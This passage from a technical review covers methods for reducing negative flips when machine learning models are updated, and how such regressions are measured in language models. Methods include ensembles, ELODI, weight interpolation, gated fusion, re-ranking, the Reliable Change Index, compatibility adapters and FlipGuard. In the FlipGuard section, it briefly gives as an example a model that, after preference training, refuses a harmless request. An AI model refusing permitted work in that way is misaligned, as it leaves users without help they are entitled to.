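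*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) argues that updates can also weaken a model's resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to deceive it. The NFR on ordinary inputs does not measure such a loss.

Developers can extend the protection to inputs from actual use by adding them to the distillation term. These inputs need no labels, because the distance between two models' logits doesn't depend on the correct answer. Without labels, though, the developer can't tell where the old model was right, so only the base weight α applies, and the new model learns the old model's mistakes on those inputs along with its correct answers. Xie and colleagues' formulation would also let a developer put a set of critical use cases directly into the penalty. The new model would then probably do well on those cases, but a low NFR on them would no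 longer be evidence that it does well on similar ones, so the developer would need a separate test set.

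## Ensembles, weight averaging and keeping the old model in use

An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained models into one answer. Developers usually build ensembles for accuracy, but ensembles also reduce negative flips, even when training doesn't penalize the new model for departing from the old one. Yan and colleagues trained two groups of 16 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, with nothing shared between the groups except the training data. They averaged the logits within each group and used one group as the old model and the other as the new one. The negative flip rate (NFR) between the two ensembles was 1.70%, compared with 6.44% between two single ResNet-18s. The ensembles were also more accurate, with error rates of about 26% instead of 30%, but that accounts for little of the drop, because the relative NFR, which adjusts for error rates, also fell, from 30.48% to 8.85%.

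### Why averaging reduces flips

Zhao and colleagues explain the effect of ensembles using the variation in each photograph's logits between training runs, described earlier. Averaging the logits of 16 models keeps their mean the same and cuts their standard deviation to a quarter. Two large ensembles of the same design therefore have nearly the same logits and give nearly the same answers.

Ensembles agree with each other on wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that two photographs, A and B, each have only two plausible labels. Across training runs, the correct label leads by an average of 1 for A and trails by an average of 1 for B, and both leads follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A single model gets A wrong in 31% of runs and B in 69%. An ensemble of 16 models gets A wrong only 2% of the time, but B 98% of the time. The average error rate over the two photographs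 is 50% in both cases, but a negative flip is much less likely between two ensembles than between two single models.

| Old model | New model | Chance that A flips | Chance that B flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Single | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Ensemble of 16 | Ensemble of 16 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Single | Ensemble of 16 | 2% | 30% | 16% |

Yan and colleagues found that as they added models to both the old and new ensembles, the error rate soon levelled off while the negative flip rate (NFR) kept falling.

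They saw the same trend when the old ensemble consisted of ResNet-18s and the new one of ResNet-50s. With 16 models in each ensemble, the NFR was 1.64%, down from 4.89% for single models, and they suggested that it might eventually reach zero here too. Zhao and colleagues' explanation implies that it would not, because two designs have different average logits and averaging does not remove that difference. In their measurements, the NFR between ensembles of different designs leveled off above zero.

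The gains were smaller when the training data changed. Ensembles lowered the NFR from 3.98% to 2.75% when the number of images per category doubled, and from 8.05% to 6.72% when the number of categories grew from 500 to 1,000. This is partly because the ensembles in these tests had only four models each, judging by the parameter counts. In the second update, the ensembles' error rate on the original categories rose by 4.45 percentage points, so at least that much of the NFR was unavoidable.

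The compute needed to run an ensemble grows in proportion to its size. Sixteen ResNet-18s have 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for one, and the system has to run all sixteen on every query. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large systems and propose the ensemble as a target for methods that need less compute.

### When only the new model is an ensemble

The table's last row applies to a developer who has already deployed a single model. The old model got some photographs like B right by luck, and a new ensemble reliably gets them wrong. Test sets normally contain more inputs like A than like B, so the benefit is usually larger than in the example, but still smaller than when both the old and new models are ensembles.

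Xie and colleagues tested a majority vote of five models as the new version on the GLUE tasks. When the five were retrained copies of BERT-base, the average negative flip rate (NFR) fell from 4.31% to 1.90%, a larger drop than with distillation. When they were BERT-large models, the ensemble lowered the average NFR only from 4.57% to 3.63%, while distillation lowered it to 2.91%. Xie and colleagues also wrote ten sets of test sentences from templates, each testing one language skill, such as recognising that a synonym leaves a question's meaning unchanged. For the update to BERT-large, the average NFR on these sets was 38% with neither method, 33% with the ensemble and 20% with distillation.

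Adding models to an ensemble reduces negative flips only up to a point. In *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) replaced BERT-base with ensembles of BERT-large on a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The negative flip rate (NFR) was 2.18% for a single new model, 2.00% for five, and 1.79% for both ten and twenty. They conclude that a new ensemble mainly removes the flips caused by chance in training and leaves those caused by the difference between the two designs. Some of the remaining flips probably occur where the old model was right by luck, which no new ensemble can reproduce.

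Xie and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of an ensemble without running several models. They fine-tuned 20 copies of BERT-base on the paraphrase test and used half of the test pairs to measure how many negative flips each copy would cause if it replaced each of the others. The copy with the lowest average, which they call the centric model, had an NFR of 2.79% on the other half, compared with 4.30% for an ordinary copy and 3.08% for an ensemble. With BERT-large, the centric model had 4.24% and the ensemble 3.64%. Half of this test is only about 200 pairs, so the centric model and the ensemble differed by no more than a pair or two in either case. Choosing a typical model still clearly helped. It adds no computation at run time, but the developer has to train 20 models to find it.

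### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Zhao and colleagues' method, ensemble logit difference inhibition (ELODI), transfers an ensemble's stability to a single model. The developer proceeds as follows.

1. Train eight copies of the new model, with different random starting parameters.
2. Average their logits for each training image.
3. Train one more model of the same design to match those averages, and deploy only that model.

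The loss in the third step is

loss = (1 − a) × classification loss + a × sum of (model's logit − ensemble's logit)²,

where a is 0.8 and the sum runs over only the ten labels with the highest logits. Those are the labels that a photograph is likely to flip to, and matching all 1,000 of ImageNet's labels gave slightly more flips (2.18% against 2.11%). The table shows the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

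| Training | Old error | New error | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 30.24% | 24.66% | 4.30% |
| Focal distillation from the old model (KL form) | 30.24% | 26.32% | 2.90% |
| Ensembles of eight on both sides | 26.34% | 22.44% | 1.95% |
| ELODI on both sides | 30.95% | 23.10% | 2.11% |

ELODI comes close to the ensembles' NFR while running only one network per query. It also lowers the new model's error rate by about 1.5 percentage points, because its teacher is better than the student. Focal distillation raises the error rate because its teacher is worse than the student. The difference is larger when the old model is weak. With an old model trained on half of the images, ELODI's new model had an error rate of 23.10% and an NFR of 2.21%, compared with 33.06% and 2.65% for focal distillation.

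The 2.11% figure is for an old model that was also trained with ELODI, which made that ResNet-18 slightly less accurate than an ordinary one. A developer using ELODI for the first time would be replacing an ordinary model. For this case, Zhao and colleagues add a second penalty, of the same form, for departing from the old model's logits. With this penalty, the NFR from an ordinary ResNet-18 to the new ResNet-50 was about 2.5%.

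After the first update, ELODI needs no reference to any earlier model, whereas distillation from the old model would require the developer to decide which predecessors to imitate. When Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 with ELODI, the NFR between versions ranged from 2.04% to 2.25%, compared with 3.92% to 4.41% without it. ELODI also reduced the NFR between two BERT-base models that classify news articles from 0.93% to 0.29%.

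The extra computation is in training. The developer has to train eight extra models, then run all eight on each image while the final model trains. Calculating their logits once in advance would take less compute, but it led to more errors and more flips.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight interpolation, the method that Schumann and colleagues propose, needs even less than ELODI, since it adds no training at all. The developer fine-tunes the old model on the enlarged training data and then mixes the weights from before and after:

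final weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight.

A weight that was 0.50 in the old model and 0.70 in the new one becomes 0.62 if α is 0.4. The developer tries several values of α on a development set and keeps one that still reaches the accuracy of ordinary retraining.

On the three sets of short texts described earlier, continuing from the old weights had already reduced flips, and interpolation reduced them further. The NFR fell from 2.8% to 1.4% on the voice-assistant requests, from 1.6% to 0.8% on the banking questions and from 2.4% to 1.5% on the news articles. Accuracy stayed about the same on the voice-assistant requests and news articles. On the banking questions it dropped from 86.3% to 85.5%, losing 0.8 of the 3.5 points the update had gained.

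Weight interpolation requires the two sets of weights to be closely related. A model fine-tuned afresh from the pre-trained weights ends up in a different low-loss region, and when Schumann and colleagues interpolated between the old model and such a model, accuracy was low along most of the path. Cai and colleagues found in preliminary tests that averaging the parameters of different parsers worked less well than averaging their predictions. Weight interpolation therefore suits updates that train an existing model on more data. It can't be used to replace BERT-base with BERT-large, because the two have different numbers of weights.

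Weight interpolation is also weaker when the update adds categories, because the old weights were not trained on them. Once the old model's share passed about a half, accuracy on the new categories quickly dropped to zero. For the voice assistant, the best choice of α gave an NFR of 1.4%, but accuracy was 83.2%, measurably lower than the 83.9% from ordinary retraining. On the news articles, the NFR was 3.6%, no better than the 3.5% from retraining.

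Distillation from the old model did about as well in the tests without new categories, with NFRs of 1.5%, 1.5% and 1.7%, so weight interpolation was clearly ahead only on the banking questions. The main advantage of weight interpolation is that the developer can change α after training. If users complain that the new model gets questions wrong that the old one got right, the developer can move the weights back towards the old model in minutes, while changing a distillation penalty would require a new training run.

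If the developer can do more training, averaging the weights of several new models before the interpolation lowers the NFR further, and still only one model has to run. When Schumann and colleagues did this with 16 models fine-tuned from the same old model with different seeds, the NFRs fell to 0.7%, 0.6% and 0.9%.

### Running both models and combining their logits

A system can also keep the old model running and mix the two models' outputs instead of their weights. In Schumann and colleagues' tests, averaging the old and new models' probabilities gave about the same trade-off as interpolating the weights when the update only added data, and a slightly better one when it added categories. Averaging the outputs doubles the computation but does not require the two models to have related weights.

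Lai and colleagues make the mixture depend on the input. In their method, gated fusion, a small network called the gate reads the new model's internal representation of the input and produces a number g between 0 and 1. The final logits are

(1 − g) × old logits / T + g × new logits,

where T is a constant that scales down the old logits. Suppose that for a favourable film review the old model's logits are 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and the new model's are 0.5 and 1.5, which is a negative flip. If T is 1 and g is 0.3, the combined logits are 1.55 and 0.45, and the answer is right again.

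The gate trains on the ordinary classification loss, with no penalty for flips. If the new model gets an example wrong and the old one gets it right, lowering g reduces the loss. The new model trains alone until the last pass through the data, when the gate is added, because a gate attached to an untrained model would quickly learn to rely on the old one. The table compares the results with those of simpler methods, including a fixed mixture that uses the same weights for every input.

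| Update from BERT-base | Test | Untreated NFR | Five new models | Fixed mixture of old and new logits | Gated fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Film reviews | 2.18% | 2.00% | 1.06% | 0.78% |
| BERT-large | Paraphrases | 4.12% | 2.25% | 1.67% | 1.18% |
| BERT-large | Questions and answers | 2.72% | 1.98% | 1.04% | 0.73% |
| ELECTRA | Film reviews | 1.63% | 1.12% | 0.89% | 0.71% |
| ELECTRA | Paraphrases | 3.73% | 3.24% | 3.28% | 2.40% |
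| ELECTRA | Questions and answers | 2.82% | 2.26% | 0.98% | 0.81% |

Gated fusion reduced flips by 62% on average and kept accuracy within 0.1 points of the untreated new model's. In most rows, however, the fixed mixture achieved most of that reduction. The gate's only input is the new model's representation, so it has to learn which kinds of input that model tends to get wrong, and a small training set gives it few mistakes to learn from. Lai and colleagues found that the gate overfitted more easily on the paraphrase test, which has only 3,700 training pairs, and introduced more new errors there.

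The benefit depends on having the old model's outputs at run time. When Lai and colleagues removed the old model after training, accuracy held up but the flips returned to roughly the untreated rate. They then stored the old model's logits for some of the test inputs and, for each of the others, used the stored logits of the most similar input. On the film reviews, in the update to ELECTRA, the NFR was 1.63% untreated, 1.26% with logits stored for half of the inputs, 0.99% with three quarters and 0.71% with all of them.

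They argue that flips on inputs outside the store matter less, because users have never seen the old model answer them. This is true for a customer who repeats the same request word for word. But people who have learned a rule about which kinds of inputs the model gets right, like the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game, will expect that rule to apply to new inputs too.

### Scoring the new model's candidates with the old one

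Mixing logits is difficult when the answer is a whole structure, such as a parse of a sentence, because two models may build it in different ways. Cai and colleagues' method, backward-congruent re-ranking, needs only a score for each finished answer. The new model generates ten candidate answers to a query, the old model calculates the probability of each, and the system returns the one with the highest probability. The method doesn't change how the new model is trained.

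The candidates have to differ enough for the old model's choice among them to matter. The new model's ten most probable answers were too similar. Cai and colleagues got better results by leaving dropout on while the new model generated candidates. Dropout switches off a random part of the network, so each candidate comes from a slightly different network. Developers normally use it only in training.

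They tested the method on the parsers and the voice-assistant model described earlier. The table's rates are based on whole sentences or requests, and the rates without the method come from a new set of training runs.

| Update | Untreated NFR | Five new models | Re-ranking | Accuracy, untreated → re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of parser, retrained | 3.69% | 2.51% | 1.12% | 63.97% → 64.36% |
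| First type of parser to second | 3.73% | 2.83% | 1.20% | 66.03% → 66.76% |
| Voice assistant, larger model | 3.16% | 2.70% | 0.69% | 87.04% → 87.49% |

The rise in accuracy is surprising because the weaker model made the final choice. Cai and colleagues suspect that it rose because the two models are misled by different wrong answers. For the voice assistant, switching off 10% of the network gave an accuracy of 88.01% and an NFR of 1.26%. Switching off 30%, as in the table, lowered both.

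To find out how much a better scorer could help, researchers replaced the old model with a perfect scorer that knew the correct answer and always picked the most accurate candidate. The negative flip rate was 0.65%, almost the same as with the old model, so nearly all the remaining flips were requests for which none of the ten candidates was right. Accuracy with the perfect scorer was 92.68%, so for about 5% of requests the old model's scores did not select the right answer even though it was among the candidates.

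Both models have to stay in memory. The old model adds a modest amount of computation, since scoring a finished answer is faster than generating one. For the first type of parser, one graphics processor generated parses for 171 sentences a second and re-ranked 244, and for the voice assistant, scoring was about five times as fast as generating. Generating the candidates takes more computation, because ten candidates require ten runs of the new model, although these can run in parallel.

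### What each method requires

| Method | Needed from the old model | Can the design change? | Work per query | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Nothing, but the old version should be an ensemble too | Yes | Every member runs | Every additional member |
| ELODI | Nothing, but the old version should be trained the same way | Yes | One model | Eight models |
| Weight interpolation | Its weights | No | One model | None |
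| Gated fusion | Its logits, live or stored | Yes | Two models | A small gate |
| Backward-congruent re-ranking | Its score for any candidate | Yes | Ten runs of the new model, plus scoring | None |

The published flip rates can't be used to rank these methods, because they come from different tasks and models. A developer's requirements often determine the choice anyway. A developer who no longer has the old model can use only the first two methods. On a phone, or wherever each query must use little compute, ELODI and weight interpolation are the realistic options. With language models, a developer can also send only the riskiest queries back to the old version.

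Weight interpolation, gated fusion and re-ranking can bring back the fault that the update was meant to remove, as can distillation from the old model. Re-ranking, for example, selects the old mistake if it is among the ten candidates and the old model still scores it highest. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that gated fusion may pass on social biases and toxic behaviour from the old model. The basic form of ELODI avoids inheriting the old model's faults because its teacher is an ensemble of new models.

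Keeping the old model in use also complicates the next update. If versions 1 and 2 are deployed together, version 3 has to be compatible with their combination. Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the last few models and weighting their scores, which takes more memory for each model kept. Lai and colleagues propose storing only the latest system's outputs, which already reflect the versions before it. Neither group tested its proposal over a series of updates.

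## Negative flips between versions of a language model

Nearly all the flip rates given so far come from comparing one answer from the old model with one from the new. That is enough for a classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, but not for a language model that draws each token, or fragment of text, at random. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one.

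If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and a developer asks it twice, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the first answer is right and the second wrong, which would look like a negative flip even though the model has not changed. A single comparison can also miss a real decline. If an update lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 60%, both versions will still answer correctly in 54% of single comparisons.

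For a model that samples its answers, it therefore makes more sense to check whether the probability of a correct answer has fallen, which can be estimated by asking the same question many times. Testing at temperature zero removes the randomness, but the result applies only to systems that also run at temperature zero.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score improves after therapy, because they need to know whether the change is larger than the questionnaire's measurement error. Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index for this purpose in 1991. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the index to language model updates, with each test question in place of a patient and repeated answers to it in place of the questionnaire.

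For each question, Cacioli calculates the share of correct answers for the old model and for the new one. The index is

RCI = (new share − old share) / S,

where S is the typical error of such a difference. It comes from the errors of the two models:

S = √(E_old² + E_new²), with E = SD × √(1 − r).

SD measures how much the share of correct answers varies from question to question. The reliability r measures how consistent a model's answers to the same question are. To estimate it, Cacioli repeatedly split each question's answers into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. If they always agree, r is 1 and the error is zero. A question counts as reliably improved if its index is above 1.96 and as reliably worsened if it is below −1.96, the usual cut-offs for a 5% risk of error.

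The experiment used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. There were 500 questions each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, S was 0.085. If Llama 3 answered a question correctly nine times out of ten and Llama 3.1 four times, the index would be −0.5 / 0.085 = −5.9, a clear loss. A difference of one answer in ten would give an index of ±1.2, which is within the error.

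| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worsened | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Median shift among the changed questions | 5 answers in 10 | 9 answers in 10 |

Llama's gain of 1.6 points thus came from changes in about a fifth of the questions, nearly as many for the worse as for the better. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen3 improved in economics, psychology and physics but got worse in law. The questions that changed for one family were almost unrelated to those that changed for the other (the correlation between their indices was 0.11).

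For the Llama models, Cacioli also compared the index with the usual test, a single answer per question at temperature zero. The single answers showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed (42%). These are cases like the drop from 90% to 60%, where the most probable answer can stay correct. Of the 329 questions that flipped in the single-answer test, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. This 25% is a share of the flipped questions, not of the unchanged questions as the preprint describes it.

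### How far to trust the index

The index uses one value of S for all the questions in an update, which makes it too lenient for some of them. Most questions in the test were so easy or so hard that a model gave the same result all ten times. These questions have no sampling error, so they lower S for the others. With S at 0.085, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if a model has an even chance on a question, two sets of ten answers from it will differ by two or more about half of the time. Cacioli lists the single value as a limitation, and reports that using separate values for easy and hard questions produced even more reliable changes. That doesn't remove the problem, because the error on a question with even chances is larger than the index assumes. Large shifts are much safer evidence. A question that goes from nine or ten correct answers to none has changed, and more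 than four fifths of the changed questions for Qwen shifted by at least four answers.

To test whether the counts could be due to chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted. In 95% of the shuffles, Llama had at most 229 improvements and Qwen at most 299, and the limits for questions that got worse were the same. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded its limit, but its 254 worsened questions did not, so taken at face value, those losses could be due to chance.

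The limits suggest another reading, because they are almost exactly the result of taking the questions that changed, 426 for Llama and 560 for Qwen, and tossing a coin to decide whether each was an improvement or a loss. A test of this kind shows only whether improvements outnumber losses. Losses could exceed the limit only if they outnumbered the improvements, so Qwen's result is little evidence of whether its losses are real.

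The Llama counts have a different fault. The shuffling test used 321 improvements and 270 losses, a total of 591 changed questions. But 11.0% and 10.3% of 2,000 are 220 and 206, and neither exceeds 229. The smaller counts are more likely to be right because they fit most of the preprint's other figures, including the 425 changed questions in the comparison with single answers.

The sample also limits what the study can show. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and Cacioli ran compressed copies of them. Cacioli's analysis of which questions changed excludes those that both versions always got right or always got wrong, 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen. The large shares of remaining questions that changed (86% for Qwen) therefore don't apply to the whole test.

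### How many correct answers ordinary updates lose

Sheng and Lu compared more updates, with one answer per question at temperature zero. They tested five updates within model families on six sets of problems: the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA (graduate-level science), the mathematics sets GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems), and the programming sets HumanEval and MBPP. All the models are open and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the conditional NFR, the share of questions the old model answered correctly that the new model got wrong.

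| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

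Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 cases. It fell only for Llama on MMLU-Pro, by 0.6 points, although Cacioli measured a gain of 1.6 points for the same update on part of the same test. A change of subjects, or from one answer to ten, is evidently enough to turn a small gain into a loss. On MATH, Mistral gained 1.8 points but failed more than half of the problems it used to solve.

The high rates on GPQA are less alarming than they look. Its questions have four options, and the models score only about 30%, little better than the 25% they would get by guessing. A correct guess that becomes a wrong guess is a negative flip, but the model has lost no knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose a correction for this. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. The share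 of questions it gets right by luck is then its error rate divided by k − 1, and

flips expected from guessing = (old error rate / (k − 1)) × new error rate.

They subtract this from the observed rate and set any negative result to zero. For the Gemma update on GPQA, the error rate fell from 72% to 64%, so guessing alone would produce flips on 0.72 / 3 × 0.64, or about 15% of all questions. The observed rate was 13%, so the corrected rate is zero. The correction also leaves no flips in Sheng and Lu's other four GPQA results.

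The Llama figures show that the correction can be too large. The formula predicts flips on 16% of the GPQA questions, but only 9% flipped. It assumes that the two versions guess independently, while closely related versions apparently often make the same guess. Subtracting 16% would therefore hide some real losses. Guessing matters much less on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. For the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 12.2% of all questions flipped, and luck accounts for 3.7 points of that under the formula.

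Harmon and colleagues used the corrected rate to compare nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, usually caused negative flips on less than 20% of the questions, with the highest rates on culture and general knowledge. Larger models had lower rates. The rates were highest for models trained narrowly on programming problems, partly because of how they formatted their answers. Some replied with a number where the test expected the letter of an option, or put the answer inside code.

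Harmon and colleagues also tried averaging the weights from before and after the training, which had worked well for Schumann and colleagues on short texts. It did not reliably help, and for two of the three models, even a small share of the old weights made the new model worse. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved further apart than in earlier studies, which would fit Schumann and colleagues' finding that averaging fails between distant models.

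### Predicting which answers will flip

If a developer could tell in advance which queries are likely to flip, the system could send those to the old model and the rest to the new one. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict flips. They rate each signal by the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen flip than to a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. A perfect signal would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5.

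The old model's confidence is an obvious candidate for predicting negative flips, since low-confidence answers seem easier to lose. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 for the five updates. It scored between 0.54 and 0.70 on the mathematics tests and between 0.44 and 0.70 on programming, where in some cases the more confident answers were slightly more likely to flip.

The new model's confidence predicted negative flips better on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On harder mathematics and on programming, it often helped to add a signal that compares the two versions. One of these, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model finds its own answer than the old model does. A large difference indicates that the update has moved the model towards an answer it would not have given before. Adding likelihood drift clearly improved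 prediction on MATH for three of the five updates. But no signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works for multiple choice because the answer is a single choice, while one wrong line can make a program fail, however fluent the rest is. The programming results are also uncertain because HumanEval produced only 10 to 17 flips per update.

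All these scores apply only when the developer already knows that the old model was right, which is rare in use. Without that knowledge, the score for the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. The new model also has low confidence on the many questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back to the old model gains nothing.

Sheng and Lu then simulated a system that sends the riskiest 10% of queries to the old model. They describe three cases in detail. The last column compares the system's accuracy when it uses the cross-version signal with the accuracy of the new model alone.

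| Update and test | Flips repaired, cross-version signal | Flips repaired, new model's confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing the 10% at random would repair about 10% of the flips, so the signals did help find them. But each query sent back can also undo a positive flip, and a better model has more positive flips than negative ones. Only the Gemma case shows a clear net gain, and it is tiny: the system repaired five of 17 flips and finished about three problems ahead. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand might do worse. The Gemma signal also requires the old model to answer every query so that the new model can score the answer, which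 means the system would save little computation compared with always running both models.

### A compatibility adapter

The remaining methods change the new model so that fewer answers flip. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) addresses a common arrangement in which a company takes a general language model, the base model, and trains a separate adapter for each task, such as summarising conversations. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the base model's weights stay fixed. When the supplier releases a new base model, the company has to retrain all its adapters. The old and new task models then differ in both base model and adapter, even if the company has not changed its training data or procedure.

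Their method trains one more adapter for each task.

1. The developer trains an ordinary adapter for the new base model, as usual.
2. A copy of it becomes the starting point of the compatibility adapter, which continues training on the same task data.
3. At each word fragment in a training answer, the developer checks whether the compatibility adapter currently predicts the right fragment.
4. If it does, the loss pulls its probabilities towards those of the new task model. If it doesn't, the loss pulls them towards those of the old task model.
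5. After training, only the new base model and the compatibility adapter need to run.

In this method, the old model takes over as teacher wherever the new one is currently wrong, whether or not the old one was right. Focal distillation instead gives extra weight to the examples that the old model got right. The table gives some of the results, with flip rates as shares of all test questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description.

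| Update | Test | Accuracy: old, new, new with compatibility adapter | NFR without → with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7%, 72.9%, 79.5% | 10.27% → 6.10% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 24.5%, 33.1%, 36.7% | 8.49% → 7.58% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 30.0%, 48.2%, 50.7% | 5.88% → 4.17% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8%, 78.0%, 77.9% | 3.09% → 3.33% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4%, 30.0%, 27.0% | 2.01% → 1.97% |

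The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 40% in negative flips, comes from the first row. On school mathematics, the adapter reduced flips by only 11% for the same update, and in one case it slightly increased them. Much of the 40% comes from the large rise in accuracy. The relative NFR, which adjusts for error rates, fell from 52% to 41%, a reduction of about a fifth.

The accuracy gain is surprising, because the new Llama was no better than the old one on HellaSwag before the extra training. Echterhoff and colleagues think the adapter combines knowledge from two separately trained models, much like an ensemble. This would also explain why the method works best when the old and new models are about equally good. A new model gains little from imitating a very weak old one. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and training the new model to imitate it lowered the new model's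 accuracy by three points while preventing almost no negative flips.

They also compared ways of choosing the teacher for the Llama update on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Imitating the old model only where it had predicted the right fragment lowered the NFR by 20%. Imitating it everywhere lowered the rate by 26%, and their own rule lowered it by 34%. Jiang and colleagues also found that imitating only the old model's correct answers was the least effective choice.

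Summaries need a different definition of a flip because they aren't simply right or wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues score each summary by how many words it shares with one written by a person, and count a negative flip whenever the new model scores lower than the old one. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, 49% of the summaries flipped, compared with 41% with the adapter. Because any drop counts, however small, two equally good models whose scores vary at random would also produce flips in about half the summaries. The researchers therefore also report the average size of the drops, which the adapter reduced too.

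The method requires both base models to divide text into the same fragments. It would not work unmodified for the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which changed the vocabulary. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the adapter may carry over biases from the old model, but they did not test this.

### Flips caused by preference training

A language model can start giving worse answers to some questions even when its base model stays the same. After learning to follow instructions, most models go through preference training, which adjusts them towards the answers that people like better. In one common method, PPO, the model writes answers, a second model trained on human judgements gives each a score (the reward), and training raises the expected score. In another, DPO, the model learns directly from pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues,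 2024) treats the model before preference training as the old model and the model after it as the new one. A negative flip is then a question that the old model answered better, for instance because the new model refuses a harmless request.

Their method adds a condition to the training.

1. With PPO, the developer has both models answer a question and compares the rewards. If the old answer scores higher by more than a small margin, the question counts as a flip.
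2. With DPO, there is no reward model to ask. The question counts as a flip if the model in training gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the old model did.
3. For each flip, the loss gets an extra term that rewards the model for making the better answer more probable. On all other questions, the preference training continues undisturbed.

The total loss is

loss = preference loss − γ × [flip] × log(probability of the better answer),

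where the bracket is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The weight γ is small, 0.005 or 0.01, because a large one would drown out the preference training. With PPO, the better answer in a flip is the old model's own. With DPO, it is the preferred answer from the training data, so the old model only helps to decide when the extra term applies.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four sets of preference data, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for the three English sets and a Chinese model for the fourth. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, preferred the old model's answer. For comparison, they also applied the extra term to every question instead of only to the flips.

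| Preference data | Training | No constraint | Constraint on all questions | FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | PPO | 26.5% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| General instructions | DPO | 39.9% | 32.2% | 31.9% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | PPO | 24.1% | 21.0% | 20.5% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | DPO | 32.2% | 36.0% | 28.3% |
| Summaries | PPO | 38.2% | 32.2% | 23.0% |
| Summaries | DPO | 48.2% | 34.1% | 23.1% |
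| Chinese questions on values | PPO | 20.1% | 21.2% | 16.1% |
| Chinese questions on values | DPO | 53.6% | 41.9% | 28.0% |

FlipGuard lowered the flip rate in every row with all three judges. The constraint on all questions did better than FlipGuard only twice, both times with a reward model as the judge. The flip rate depends heavily on the judge. For DPO on general instructions without any constraint, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the old answer in 39.9% of cases, the language model Llama 3 70B in 24.1% and a reward model in 55.9%. The rates are therefore informative only when compared under the same judge.

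On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, FlipGuard reduced negative flips but also prevented some of the improvements that the training was for. GPT-4 Turbo rated the new model's answer better in 50.0% of cases after plain DPO and in 44.1% with FlipGuard.

Preference training can also damage skills unrelated to the preferences. After DPO on the general instructions, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 39.9% to 5.5%, so at least 34% of its answers must be negative flips. With FlipGuard, which Zhu and colleagues did not design for this problem, the score still fell to 24.7%.

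### Adding abstention without losing answers

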